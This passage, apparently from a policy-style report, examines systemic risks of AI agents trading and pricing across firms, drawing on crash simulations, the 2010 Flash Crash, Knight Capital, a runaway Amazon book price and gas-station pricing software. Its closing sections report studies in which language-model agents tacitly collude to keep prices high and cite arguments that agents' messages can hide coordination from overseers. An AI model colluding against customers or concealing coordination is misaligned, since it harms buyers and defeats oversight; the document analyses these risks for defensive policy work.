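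Language models may be close to that value. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the price and the stock's true value. The variance of what remained was 0.021 for a single model and could fall no lower than 0.010, about half, however many models were used. More capable models were more alike, and sharing a provider made no significant difference. The capability result rests on 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models, so it is less certain than it would be with 21 separate observations.

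Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, applies this reasoning to wealth management by agents that run investment portfolios for millions of clients. Kohli assumes that 60% of the variation in an agent's market view comes from the model and 40% from the client's circumstances. Of the model's part, 48% is common to all providers (an estimate taken from Ross and colleagues) and the other 52% is common only to clients of the same provider. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and at that level of concentration two randomly chosen clients have a 66% chance of sharing a provider. The correlation between their agents' views is therefore

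r = 0.6 × (0.48 + 0.52 × 0.66) ≈ 0.49

All those clients together amount to 1/r, or about 2.0, independent decision-makers. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the number would rise only to 3.5. Kohli takes the 48% from the earlier measurement, so this result does not confirm it.

### Simulated markets

Agreement among agents can also be useful. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one stock whose true value they controlled, and used language-model agents to replace traders who bought and sold at random. The more agents took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's input in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were agents, the average gap between price and value rose to five to seven times the baseline. The comments also told the agents to trade on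 the lower estimate, so the models' tendency to follow instructions may explain part of this effect.

Agents can also make a crash worse without false information, by selling when the price falls. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first measured how three models handle a position of 300 shares. They gave each model 108 market snapshots, three times each. Without news, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if its position was already losing money. Gemini 3.5 Flash bought some dips but also sold some losing positions.

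Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a stock worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, following the probabilities measured for one model. Other traders bought whenever the price was below $100 and sold whenever it was above. Without agents, a large selling program similar to the one in the 2010 flash crash lowered the price by 9.2%. The price fell 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents and 23.7% with 800. The agents were coupled through the price, because each sale lowered the price that the others saw at their next decision. The effect depended heavily on the model. The price fell 11.6% with 800 Gemini agents, and Luna agents made no difference.

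Each selling probability in the simulation comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents mostly stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. They also checked the simulation with live calls to Luna after a fake news headline, and the market crashed about as often as it did with the measured probabilities. They did not report a live check of the DeepSeek agents in the larger crash.

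Kohli simulated 20 large US stocks, with price movements drawn from 33 years of real returns. Many of the agents follow rules meant to protect their clients, such as selling when prices become more volatile or halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss. Kohli measured the five-day market fall that the agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. It grew from 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market to 2.16% when they managed 15%. Surprisingly, it did not grow when more clients used the same model. Replacing the dominant provider with ten equal ones changed the fall by only 0.2% of its size, well within the margin of error.

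Kohli's explanation is that an agent's view of the market mostly moves money between stocks, so similar views crowd clients into the same stocks without making them leave the market. Clients leave together because their protective rules react to the same price swings.

The concentration of agents among providers mattered when a single provider failed. Kohli gave all agents on one provider's model a falsely pessimistic signal for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when the provider served about 80% of agents, 0.67% when it served 40%, and 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider received the false signal, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3% regardless of how agents were divided among providers.

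Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing systemic risk requires limiting dependence on any one model. Kohli's results support this for a failure at one provider but not for market-wide selling. The disagreement is hard to settle with this evidence because Kohli's agents follow fixed rules instead of running on language models, and the market-wide selling comes from rules that Kohli chose to include.

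The type of AI can also affect whether investors start a run on a fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (European Central Bank, 2026) simulates investors deciding whether to withdraw their money, and compares two types of AI facing the same incentives. Investors that used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward, all withdrew even when the fund was strong enough to survive, because each default during training had lowered the value they assigned to staying. Investors that ran on language models never withdrew from a strong fund, but when the fund was neither strong nor weak, they struggled to coordinate and were harder to predict.

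The Bank for International Settlements is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on a larger test of how language-model agents behave as portfolio managers in a simulated market (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). They plan to compare these agents with rule-based ones and look for what makes them act alike. There are no results yet.

A simulated market can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a crash, but not how often real markets meet them. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly calls flash crashes and simultaneous selling by AI agents "mechanistically plausible". Nobody outside the trading firms knows how many agents hold the same stock and run on the same model with similar instructions, and Kohli notes that data on agents' trades do not yet exist at scale. The simulations also simplify how other investors behave. Real investors might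 buy more as prices fall and stop a crash early, or sell ahead of the agents and deepen it.

The number 400 also means little without the size of the market. Wang and Saxena chose a market about as deep as the one for a thinly traded stock. In a related test with a fake headline, the number of agents needed to cause a crash grew roughly in proportion to the market's depth.

The trading simulations support the premise that agents can react to each other through a price, but they provide little evidence of how strongly purchasing agents do so. A trading agent sees a new price every second and can sell its whole position in one order. A purchasing agent buying goods such as cake boxes often deals with a few suppliers whose prices change slowly, and the goods take days to arrive.

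### Varied models and instructions

If similar reactions cause the damage, making the agents less alike should reduce it. Wang and Saxena tested this by varying the 400 DeepSeek agents in the larger crash.

| Agents in the market | Fall in price |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| 400 on one model with the same instructions | 17.3% |
| 400 with five different investor profiles | 14.1% |
| 400 deciding at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 13.3% |
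| 400 divided among three models | 12.8% |

Every kind of variety reduced the effect, but none removed it. When all 400 agents used the same model, the falls were 17.3% for DeepSeek, 10.8% for Gemini and 9.2% for Luna, an average of 12.4%. Mixing the three models gave almost the same figure, so the improvement seems to come from replacing many DeepSeek agents with models that produced smaller falls, rather than from variety itself. Adding the other models to a market of only Luna agents would have made it less stable.

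Varied instructions can backfire in the same way. The five profiles included a buy-and-hold saver and a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall. With a single set of instructions, 400 Luna agents had made no difference to the crash, but with the profiles they deepened it from 9.2% to 12.7%. In the test with a fake headline, 200 DeepSeek agents crashed the market in about 93% of runs without the profiles and 4% with them. With 400 agents, the market still crashed in every run despite the profiles.

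Kohli found that giving clients' protective rules different thresholds and settings reduced the agents' worst market-wide falls by 52%, but adding strong random noise to the agents' views increased those falls by 12% and led to far more trading. A wealth manager can vary the settings among its own clients, but it usually cannot tell whether a competitor's agents will sell at the same time as its own.

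## How this differs from algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading, in which a program decides when to buy or sell a security and sends the order itself, is the closest precedent for trade between agents. Competing firms let their programs trade with each other this way long before language models existed. It has produced two well-documented failures. In the Flash Crash of 2010, many firms' programs reacted to each other. At Knight Capital in 2012, the fault was inside one firm, and its own staff could have stopped it.

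### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The crash centered on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was then worth about $50,000, and all E-mini trading took place on Globex, the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote a joint report on the day's events. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's timeline at length.

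The main share indices had already fallen more than 4% that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the extra trades were only other programs passing the same contracts back and forth.

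High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts. So did slower investors and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought cheap E-minis while selling the matching shares, or shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. These trades spread the fall in prices from the futures market to the stock market.

By 2:45 the fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting on Globex covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At its average pace, the program alone would have filled those orders in under half a minute.

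At that moment, software on Globex paused all trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level. One stop order can lower the price enough to set off the next, and trading pauses if such a chain would move the E-mini more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but nobody can buy or sell until an auction sets a new opening price.

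According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, trading resumed at 1056.75, slightly above the last price before the pause, and the E-mini climbed to 1097 within three minutes. Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 level. IT Brew recounts that Accenture's shares fell from nearly $40 to one cent and recovered within seconds. By 3:08 the E-mini had nearly returned to its level before the drop, and most shares had recovered too. The exchanges later canceled the most extreme trades.

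On Globex, nobody had to notice the fault, understand it or look for a person with authority, so D, A and S were all close to zero. But the pause covered only Globex and could not stop trading in the individual shares on other exchanges.

CME Group (2010) credits the pause with bringing back buyers and starting the recovery. The timing fits, but CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause. Buyers might also have returned because the E-mini had become cheap.

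### What caused the crash

Kirilenko and colleagues studied how other traders responded to the large sale. They had a record of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, with an identifier for each account. They used these records to pick out the accounts that normally bought and resold during the day without building up a large position. They classed the most active of these accounts as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers.

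The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the earlier days. They tended to buy just before the price rose and sell just before it fell, probably because their programs reacted to news slightly faster than others could update their offers. The market makers did change their behavior. Together, the two groups never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, or 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell. Once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, only a much lower price could attract other buyers. A crash like this can happen without a malfunction or bad news about the companies whose shares are falling.

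The regulators based part of their joint report on an early version of the same study, so the study is not fully independent evidence for it.

Others disagree about how much the large sale mattered. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that regulators, in their first review, thought the turmoil might have caused the fall in the futures price, rather than the reverse. Kirilenko and colleagues list several later accounts. The data company Nanex argued that the fund company never submitted orders that would execute immediately, so its program waited for buyers and did not chase the price down. But Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. They suspect that the usual link between the E-mini and the S&P 500 fund broke down. Easley and colleagues found abnormal order flow hours before the crash.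 In 2015, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash through large sell orders that he never meant to execute.

CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", which still seems the safest reading. Encouragingly for intervention, the pause worked in five seconds because it did not depend on knowing the cause, which experts were still debating years later.

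### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software mistakenly traded shares for 45 minutes, losing the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that misread one instruction as another.

Knight's order router divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg once a customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again. In July 2012 Knight installed new code meant to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a setting in each order, that had once switched Power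 Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers during the installation, and nobody checked the work.

On 1 August, the flag started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter and kept sending orders. Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff generally did not read messages of that type. When the market opened at 9:30, senior employees saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The account also mixed trades from several sources, which made the cause hard to find. While the router kept trading, the technology team looked for the fault and removed the new code from the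 seven healthy servers, which switched on Power Peg there as well.

D was therefore short, and it could have ended before the market opened. A took up most of the 45 minutes. Knight could have disconnected the router at any time, but it had no procedure for deciding when to do so. Knight later paid $12 million in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated orders.

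Knight could see and stop its whole system, so the premises about visibility and control did not hold, yet its staff acted too late. A firm can run out of time without being part of a chain, and many firms would gain more from a tested off switch than from any agreement with trading partners. The case also offers some support for the argument about chains, because if one firm took 45 minutes to deal with a fault in its own software, three firms with separate records would probably have taken longer.

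Knight's trades did affect other firms. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%, so other investors bought and sold at distorted prices. But stopping the faulty orders didn't require fixing any other firm's software.

### Comparing exchanges, electronic ordering and agents

Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing lessons for systems of many agents from the regulation of financial markets. How many of those lessons apply depends on how similar the two are. Comparing agents only with trading on exchanges makes them look newer than they are, because firms in many sectors already let their software deal with other firms' software. Large retailers have for decades sent suppliers purchase orders as standardized electronic messages, a practice called electronic data interchange. The retailer's stock program can send an order when shelves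 run low, and the supplier's program can schedule the delivery, without anyone at either firm reading the order.

| | Algorithmic trading | Electronic ordering | Agents across firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Fixed fields | Fixed fields | Ordinary language as well as fixed fields |
| Where they deal | One exchange or a few linked ones | Many private connections | Many channels, some of them open to anyone |
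| Counterparties | Accounts known to the exchange or a broker | Partners with a contract | Partners, and possibly strangers |
| Common warning sign | A public price | None | None |
| Who owes whom | Each side deals with a clearing house | Each firm owes the other directly | Each firm owes the other directly |
| What the program can do | One task, along set routes | One task, along set routes | Many tasks, with tools and routes it finds itself |
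| Sectors | Finance | Many | Many |

Agents are much closer to electronic ordering than to algorithmic trading in four of the table's seven rows: where they deal, the warning sign, who owes whom and the sectors. These conditions make the 2010 trading pause hard to copy, but firms have lived with them for decades, so they cannot by themselves explain why the window for intervention would shrink now.

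Globex could stop every E-mini trader because all of them traded there, and a single price was enough to trigger the pause. Nobody in the cake-box chain can stop all the firms, and the bakery, the box factory and the mill have no common price that would plunge when the order is ten times too large. Each firm can still measure its own order sizes and spending, as Knight could have done with its $2 million limit.

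A public price is also a less reliable alarm than the Flash Crash suggests. Wang and Saxena's simulated market included the trading pause that US exchanges now apply to single stocks, but the pause was not triggered in any of the 300 runs in which agents sold after a fake headline.

A clearing house makes mistakes on an exchange easier to contain. It stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the trade to both, so one trader's failure doesn't immediately become the other's loss. E-minis also settle in cash. A trader who has bought too many can sell them to anyone, and may lose money but isn't left with unwanted goods. The bakery can't do this with 18,000 surplus boxes, which may have its name on them. It needs the box factory's consent to cancel, and the factory needs the mill's, as they did when clerks placed the orders.

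Traders on Globex cannot see whom they are trading with, but the exchange can identify every account, which is how Kirilenko and colleagues could sort the traders afterwards. In trade between firms, a company often knows its direct counterparty, as the bakery knows the box factory, but nobody has a list of everyone in the chain.

Even fast transactions between strangers are not new. While a web page loads, programs bid for its advertising space on behalf of many advertisers, and the winning advertiser may never have heard of the website. But these programs bid in a fixed format through an established exchange, and they can buy only advertising space.

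### Language and new routes

Agents' use of ordinary language is more plausibly new. An E-mini order specifies a price, a quantity and whether to buy or sell, which leaves little to interpret. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that agents need free-form messages to handle varied tasks, but that such messages can hide coordination even from an overseer who reads all of them. They acknowledge that they are anticipating threats that the design of these systems makes possible but that few people have yet observed.

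Fixed formats do not rule out misunderstandings either. The same flag had two meanings across Knight's servers, but an engineer could find the ambiguity by comparing the code on all eight. Ambiguity in a message between AI agents can be harder to find, because one model may misread a sentence that another model, or the same model the next day, reads correctly.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also argue that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. That is true, but the Flash Crash had already shown it for ordinary programs. As far as anyone knows, the fund company's program and the high-frequency traders' programs all worked as their owners intended.

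Agents' ability to find new tools and routes probably matters most for the window for intervention. Knight's router could send orders only to the trading venues its engineers had connected. A retailer's ordering program similarly deals with a list of suppliers, and people at both firms have to work to connect a new one. When something goes wrong, staff at least know which firms to call. An agent that can search for suppliers may place an order with a firm it found a minute earlier. If that firm refuses or shuts down, the agent may go to another.

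This would lengthen A, because the operator must first find out whom the agent has dealt with, and S, because the list may still be growing. It could also defeat a partial stop, because the bakery's faulty agent may place the same order elsewhere if the box factory blocks it. Electronic ordering carried less of this risk. It is uncertain how often the risk will arise, since firms can restrict an agent to approved suppliers and many will want to.

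Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant, gave IT Brew a hypothetical example of how harm might spread outside finance. A retailer's agent has a rule to order 12 months of inventory from China and searches a marketplace of vendors for the best price. The surge in demand could drive up prices, and such marketplaces have no circuit breakers, the automatic rules that pause trading. But an ordinary program with the same rule could place the same order. Language models would matter mainly if they led many more firms to automate such purchases, or to react the same way to the same news. Both are possible, but the example provides no evidence of either.

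### Differences that favor safety

The first advantage that agents buying goods have over trading programs is that their transactions are smaller. The bakery's agent had $900 to spend on boxes, while the fund company's program had $4.1 billion of futures to sell. A firm can usually absorb a mistake in one small purchase without anyone having to act quickly.

Small transactions are safe only if something limits their number, though. Knight's 4 million trades averaged about 100 shares each, and none would have looked alarming alone. Knight had a limit on the total but did not enforce it. A payment mandate would close this gap if ordinary software enforced its spending limit on the total, not just on each purchase.

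An agent can also stop and ask a person. The fund company's program had no instruction to check with anyone as the price collapsed. A programmer could have added one, but only for foreseen situations, whereas a language model can ask about something nobody foresaw and explain it in words. Waiting for an answer also usually does less harm in procurement. A trader who waits ten minutes may miss the price, but cake boxes due on Friday can usually be ordered an hour later. Much depends on whether the agent recognizes that it should ask. In the bakery example, it had misread the quantity and detected nothing unusual.

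Finally, an agent may recognize an absurd price. Some of the strangest trades in the Flash Crash happened because of stub quotes, which are offers to buy at prices so low, such as one cent, that nobody expects anyone to accept them. Programs accepted them because they had orders to sell at any price. A language model that had to approve the sale of an Accenture share for one cent would very likely object, since its training data includes much about what companies are worth.

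It is less clear that models notice plausible false information. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold their whole position after one fake headline. They did the same after reading the text of a real hoax, a press release in 2000 that cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. The Emulex release is a hard test because it also fooled human investors, but the result suggests that a firm should not rely on the model's judgment alone. In the simulation, strict loss limits outside the model prevented the crash, but Wang and Saxena found no such limit in any of the seven academic trading systems whose code they examined.

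## Runaway loops between pricing and bidding programs

The bakery's mistaken order traveled in one direction, to the box factory and then to the mill. When two programs react to each other, a change can also come back to the program that started it. The *loop gain* is the factor by which one trip around such a loop multiplies a disturbance. If it is above one, the disturbance grows with every trip, and two programs can push a price to absurd levels even though each does what its owner wanted. In the best-known example, which involved no artificial intelligence, two booksellers each set their price by multiplying the other's by a fixed number.

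### A biology book for $23.7 million

In April 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's laboratory at UC Berkeley looked on Amazon for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, recounts that used copies started at $35.54, but both new copies cost more than $1.7 million. He kept reloading the page until he understood the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by

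0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

With a loop gain of 1.268 a day, the prices doubled in just under three days.

Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011) gives the more expensive copy's price on the first day as $2,198,177.95. Counting back one round a day from the peak on 18 April puts that day at 8 April. Multiplying the first price by the unrounded gain of 1.268429 for each of the ten rounds gives about $23,698,700. Bordeebook's price on 18 April was $23,698,655.93, so the two multiplications explain the whole rise to within $50.

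Amazon shows every seller's price, so both firms could have seen both prices at any time, but neither could see the other's rule. Each rule is harmless against a rival whose price is fixed. If the rival always charges $50, profnath's rule gives $49.92 and bordeebook's gives $63.53, and neither price changes again. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than everyone else. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered, which would explain the markup. Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, adds that a higher price can suggest a better copy or a better bookseller. Both men were guessing as outsiders, but under either explanation, testing one seller's program against a fixed price would have found nothing wrong.

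On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credits profnath with noticing the problem. Either seller could have ended the climb alone by switching off its own program, because a loop between two programs stops when one of them does.

The book's price didn't return to normal at once. On 23 April Anderson found it back up at $237.19. The old rules would have raised it from $134.97 to $217 in two rounds or $275 in three, so something else had probably changed. By 26 April, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m* (2011), profnath had dropped out. Bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy, while a larger seller wanted $197.67 for one in better condition.

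The loop may have run for a long time before anyone noticed. Starting from an ordinary price of $135, the two programs would have needed 41 days to reach $2.2 million and ten more to reach the peak. If so, D, the time until someone notices a fault, was about seven weeks, even though the error was on a public web page. The delay did no harm because nobody bought the book. But Gregory describes programs that change prices every hour, and at one round an hour the same climb would take 51 hours.

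### Growth, settling and swings

Most sellers have a reason to tie their prices to something other than a rival's price, such as their own costs. Suppose two wholesalers sell cake boxes, and one round of reactions turns a price p into

next price = $20 + g × p

where g is the loop gain. With g at 0.5, the price settles at 20/(1 − 0.5) = $40. If a typing error adds $10, the excess shrinks to $5 after one round and $2.50 after two. With g at 1.268, the excess grows to $12.68 and then $16.08, and the $20 tied to costs does nothing to hold it back.

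The booksellers' rules had no such anchor, so a gain below one would not have produced a sensible price either. If two programs each undercut the other by 1%, the gain is 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.98, and their prices fall toward zero. Gregory thinks this outcome is more common. Many used books end up priced at a penny, and the sellers make their profit on shipping. A price floor would stop the fall earlier.

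A cap does the same for a rising price. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $200, profnath's would have stopped at $199.66. Both rules would have stayed in place and the book would still have been overpriced, but the error would have stayed small. Eisen noticed that neither program had such a check.

Buyers normally restrain a price by refusing to pay it. Here their refusal prevented harm but had no effect on the loop, because neither rule took sales into account. A program that cut the price after a week without a sale would have counteracted the increases. The refusal also depended on who was buying. A biologist wouldn't pay $2 million, but a purchasing agent told to get a new copy and given no spending limit might conceivably have done so.

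Prices can also swing back and forth if the reaction goes against the disturbance, which makes g negative. If g is −0.5, an error of $10 becomes −$5, then $2.50, and dies out. If g is −1.2, the same error becomes −$12, then $14.40, and keeps growing. Delay tends to make swings worse, because a firm that reacts to old figures keeps correcting after the problem has reversed.

### Agents that switch insurers together

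Reid and colleagues give a hypothetical example of such swings. A few companies sell much the same service, such as insurance or household energy, and many customers leave the shopping to agents. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and a large number of agents switch to it at once. The insurer responds by raising its price. The agents then all move to the next insurer, which also raises its price.

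Suppose 10,000 agents each buy a policy every week from the cheaper of two insurers, A and B. An insurer that gets all the customers raises its price by $10 for the next week, and one that gets none cuts its price by $10. A starts at $500 and B at $505. All the agents choose A, so A goes to $510 and B to $495. They then all choose B, and the prices return to $500 and $505. This two-week cycle repeats indefinitely, even though every agent buys the cheaper policy every time.

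Now suppose sales figures reach the insurers a week late. In the week its customers leave, A still sees the previous week's rush, so it raises its price a second time. A's price ends up swinging between $490 and $520 instead of between $500 and $510, and a full cycle takes six weeks.

A little reluctance to switch would prevent this. If the customers were evenly divided at the start and the agents ignored differences below $20, nobody would move and neither insurer would have a reason to change its price. Many people already ignore small price differences because changing insurers takes effort. An agent that does the work for them removes this protection.

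In the two-week cycle, each price stays within a $10 band, so an alarm for extreme prices would never go off, even though 10,000 policies move between insurers every week. A count of switches across the market would reveal the problem immediately. But each insurer sees only its own customers arrive and leave, and might mistake the first influx for the result of a successful price cut.

Any program that picks the cheapest offer could start this cycle. According to Reid and colleagues, AI agents could bring feedback this fast and this large to markets outside high-frequency trading. Whether they do depends on how many households let an agent switch for them without asking.

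### Loops on record

Early search advertising had a well-documented loop. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions*, studied bids at Overture, a company that sold places beside search results. Advertisers paid what they bid, so rivals outbid each other in small steps until one of them found the top place too expensive and dropped its bid, and then the bids began to climb again. They could not keep rising as the book's price did, because a click had limited value to an advertiser.

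Harrington (2024) describes cycles in which gasoline prices rise sharply and then fall gradually. In Wang and Saxena's simulations, the agents that sold when prices fell also formed a loop through the market price.

Eisen thought it impossible that his laboratory had stumbled on the only upward price spiral. He is probably right, but he could see this one only because both prices were on a public page. Outsiders cannot see the prices that firms quote each other in private, so a shortage of known cases there would be weak evidence that loops are rare. None of the book, advertising and gasoline cases involved language-model agents.

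### Prices that settle too high

Pricing programs can also settle on a price that is too high and stay there. In *tacit collusion*, competitors keep prices up by reacting to each other, without an agreement. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) explains how this can work. Sellers that keep their prices high benefit from their rivals' high prices, and a seller that undercuts its rivals soon faces price cuts from them.

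The threat of a price war deters undercutting more strongly when competitors react quickly. Suppose a gas station earns an extra $20 an hour by undercutting its neighbor until the neighbor responds, and the price war that follows costs it $100. If the neighbor's manager checks prices once a day, the station can earn up to $480 before the war starts. If a program responds within five minutes, the station earns less than $2, so the cut is not worth making.

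Unlike the booksellers' loop, this one is stable. After a price cut and the punishment that follows, prices return to their high level. They don't keep climbing from round to round, so no price looks absurd.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error, by having them set prices against each other in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices.

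The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, far more than a real shop could run as experiments. Clark and Ershov report that commercial pricing software starts by training on past data, which may shorten the process. They also cite work by Asker and colleagues suggesting that the effect on competition can depend on how the programs learn, and conclude that theorists don't agree on whether pricing software leads to collusion.

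Language models don't need such a training period. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, had language models set prices in a simulated market with a few sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Harmless-looking changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Prices seem to have stayed high partly because the models avoided cuts that might start a price war. The models behaved similarly as bidders in simulated auctions.

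These are still simulations, in which customers follow a formula and no manager, new competitor or angry buyer interferes. The models' sensitivity to wording also makes it hard to predict what they would do under real firms' instructions. A firm could presumably tell its agent to compete hard, but would give up profit by doing so.

### Gas stations in Germany and Sweden

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for gas stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the country's public fuel price data to study what happened next. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the paper, describe the method in a separate article.

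Nobody publishes which stations use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it responded to competitors, and how its prices reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, which fits the timing of the software's release.

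Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the study estimated the software's effect from differences in how widely each station's brand had adopted it. Margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software.

The size of the increase is less certain. An earlier working paper by Assad put it at 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations had adopted. Clark and Ershov, summarizing the study shortly before publication, give roughly 15% overall and almost 40% in markets of two or three stations. MSI (2024), announcing a talk by Ershov, gives 30% for those small markets, and Reid and colleagues cite roughly 36%. The published article's abstract gives no percentage. All these sources report an increase,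 and "about a third" is a fair summary for small markets where every station adopted.

These figures are for margins, not prices. If a station earns 8 cents on a liter that sells for €1.40, a 40% higher margin adds about 3 cents to the price.

The software may have had this effect by changing how stations responded to price cuts. Where all stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. That fits the theory of punishment, but it also fits a simpler explanation. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) shows in a model that simple pricing rules can raise prices even when firms compete normally, because a firm that knows its rival will respond to every cut automatically has less reason to make one.

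The measurement has two other weaknesses. The study infers adoption, so some "adopters" may have changed their behavior for another reason. A brand that introduced new software may also have changed its pricing policy in other ways at the same time, and this method would have trouble separating those changes from the software's effect. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behavior by any company involved.

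*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg 2025) avoids part of this problem by using detailed Swedish data on which station used which program from 2021 to 2023. The few stations that used AI changed prices much more often and had somewhat lower margins on average, though they charged relatively more during the afternoon peak. This counts against the idea that AI pricing always raises margins, but it does little to contradict the German results. German margins rose where all the competitors used AI, and Sweden can have had few such places because only a handful of its stations used AI. Friberg also found that in markets with two stations, programs responded to price cuts faster than people did.

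### Who would notice, and who could act

Anyone who opened the page for *The Making of a Fly* could tell that something had gone wrong, but a driver who pays 3 cents more per liter cannot, because fuel prices change by more than that for ordinary reasons. Assad and colleagues needed years of price data and a statistical method to detect the change. A fault like this could have a D of several years or might never be noticed.

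The firms have little reason to look for tacit collusion. Profnath gained nothing from a price nobody would pay, but a station with higher margins gains every day. Reid and colleagues point out that tacit collusion usually benefits the firms that run the agents, at their customers' expense. It also needs no messages between the agents, so someone who read all their communications could still miss it.

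A, the time needed to understand a fault and find someone entitled to act, may be just as long. Competition authorities usually look for communication between competitors. Clark and Ershov note that in most jurisdictions a firm does not break competition law merely by adopting pricing software on its own, even if high prices follow. An official who noticed the margins might therefore have no power to order a change. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that, if evidence of harm grew, firms accused of an infringement might have to prove that their software had not contributed to it.

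Officials have more to base a legal case on when competitors use the same company's pricing program. Fisher (2025) lists US cases about apartment rents, hotel rooms and payments by health insurers. The plaintiffs allege that competitors fed private data to one company's pricing program and accepted the prices it recommended. A court can examine the data and the contracts even if the competitors never spoke to each other.

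Authorities could also test pricing programs before firms use them. Clark and Ershov suggest simulating price cuts and flagging any program that responds with punishments that keep prices high. They see one advantage over investigating human cartels, which is that inspectors can read a program's pricing rule in its code. Inspectors mostly lose this advantage with a language model, because its code contains no such rule. The model's written reasoning may reveal one, and testers can still observe how the model responds, but Fish and colleagues' results suggest that a small change in its instructions could make the test results out of date.

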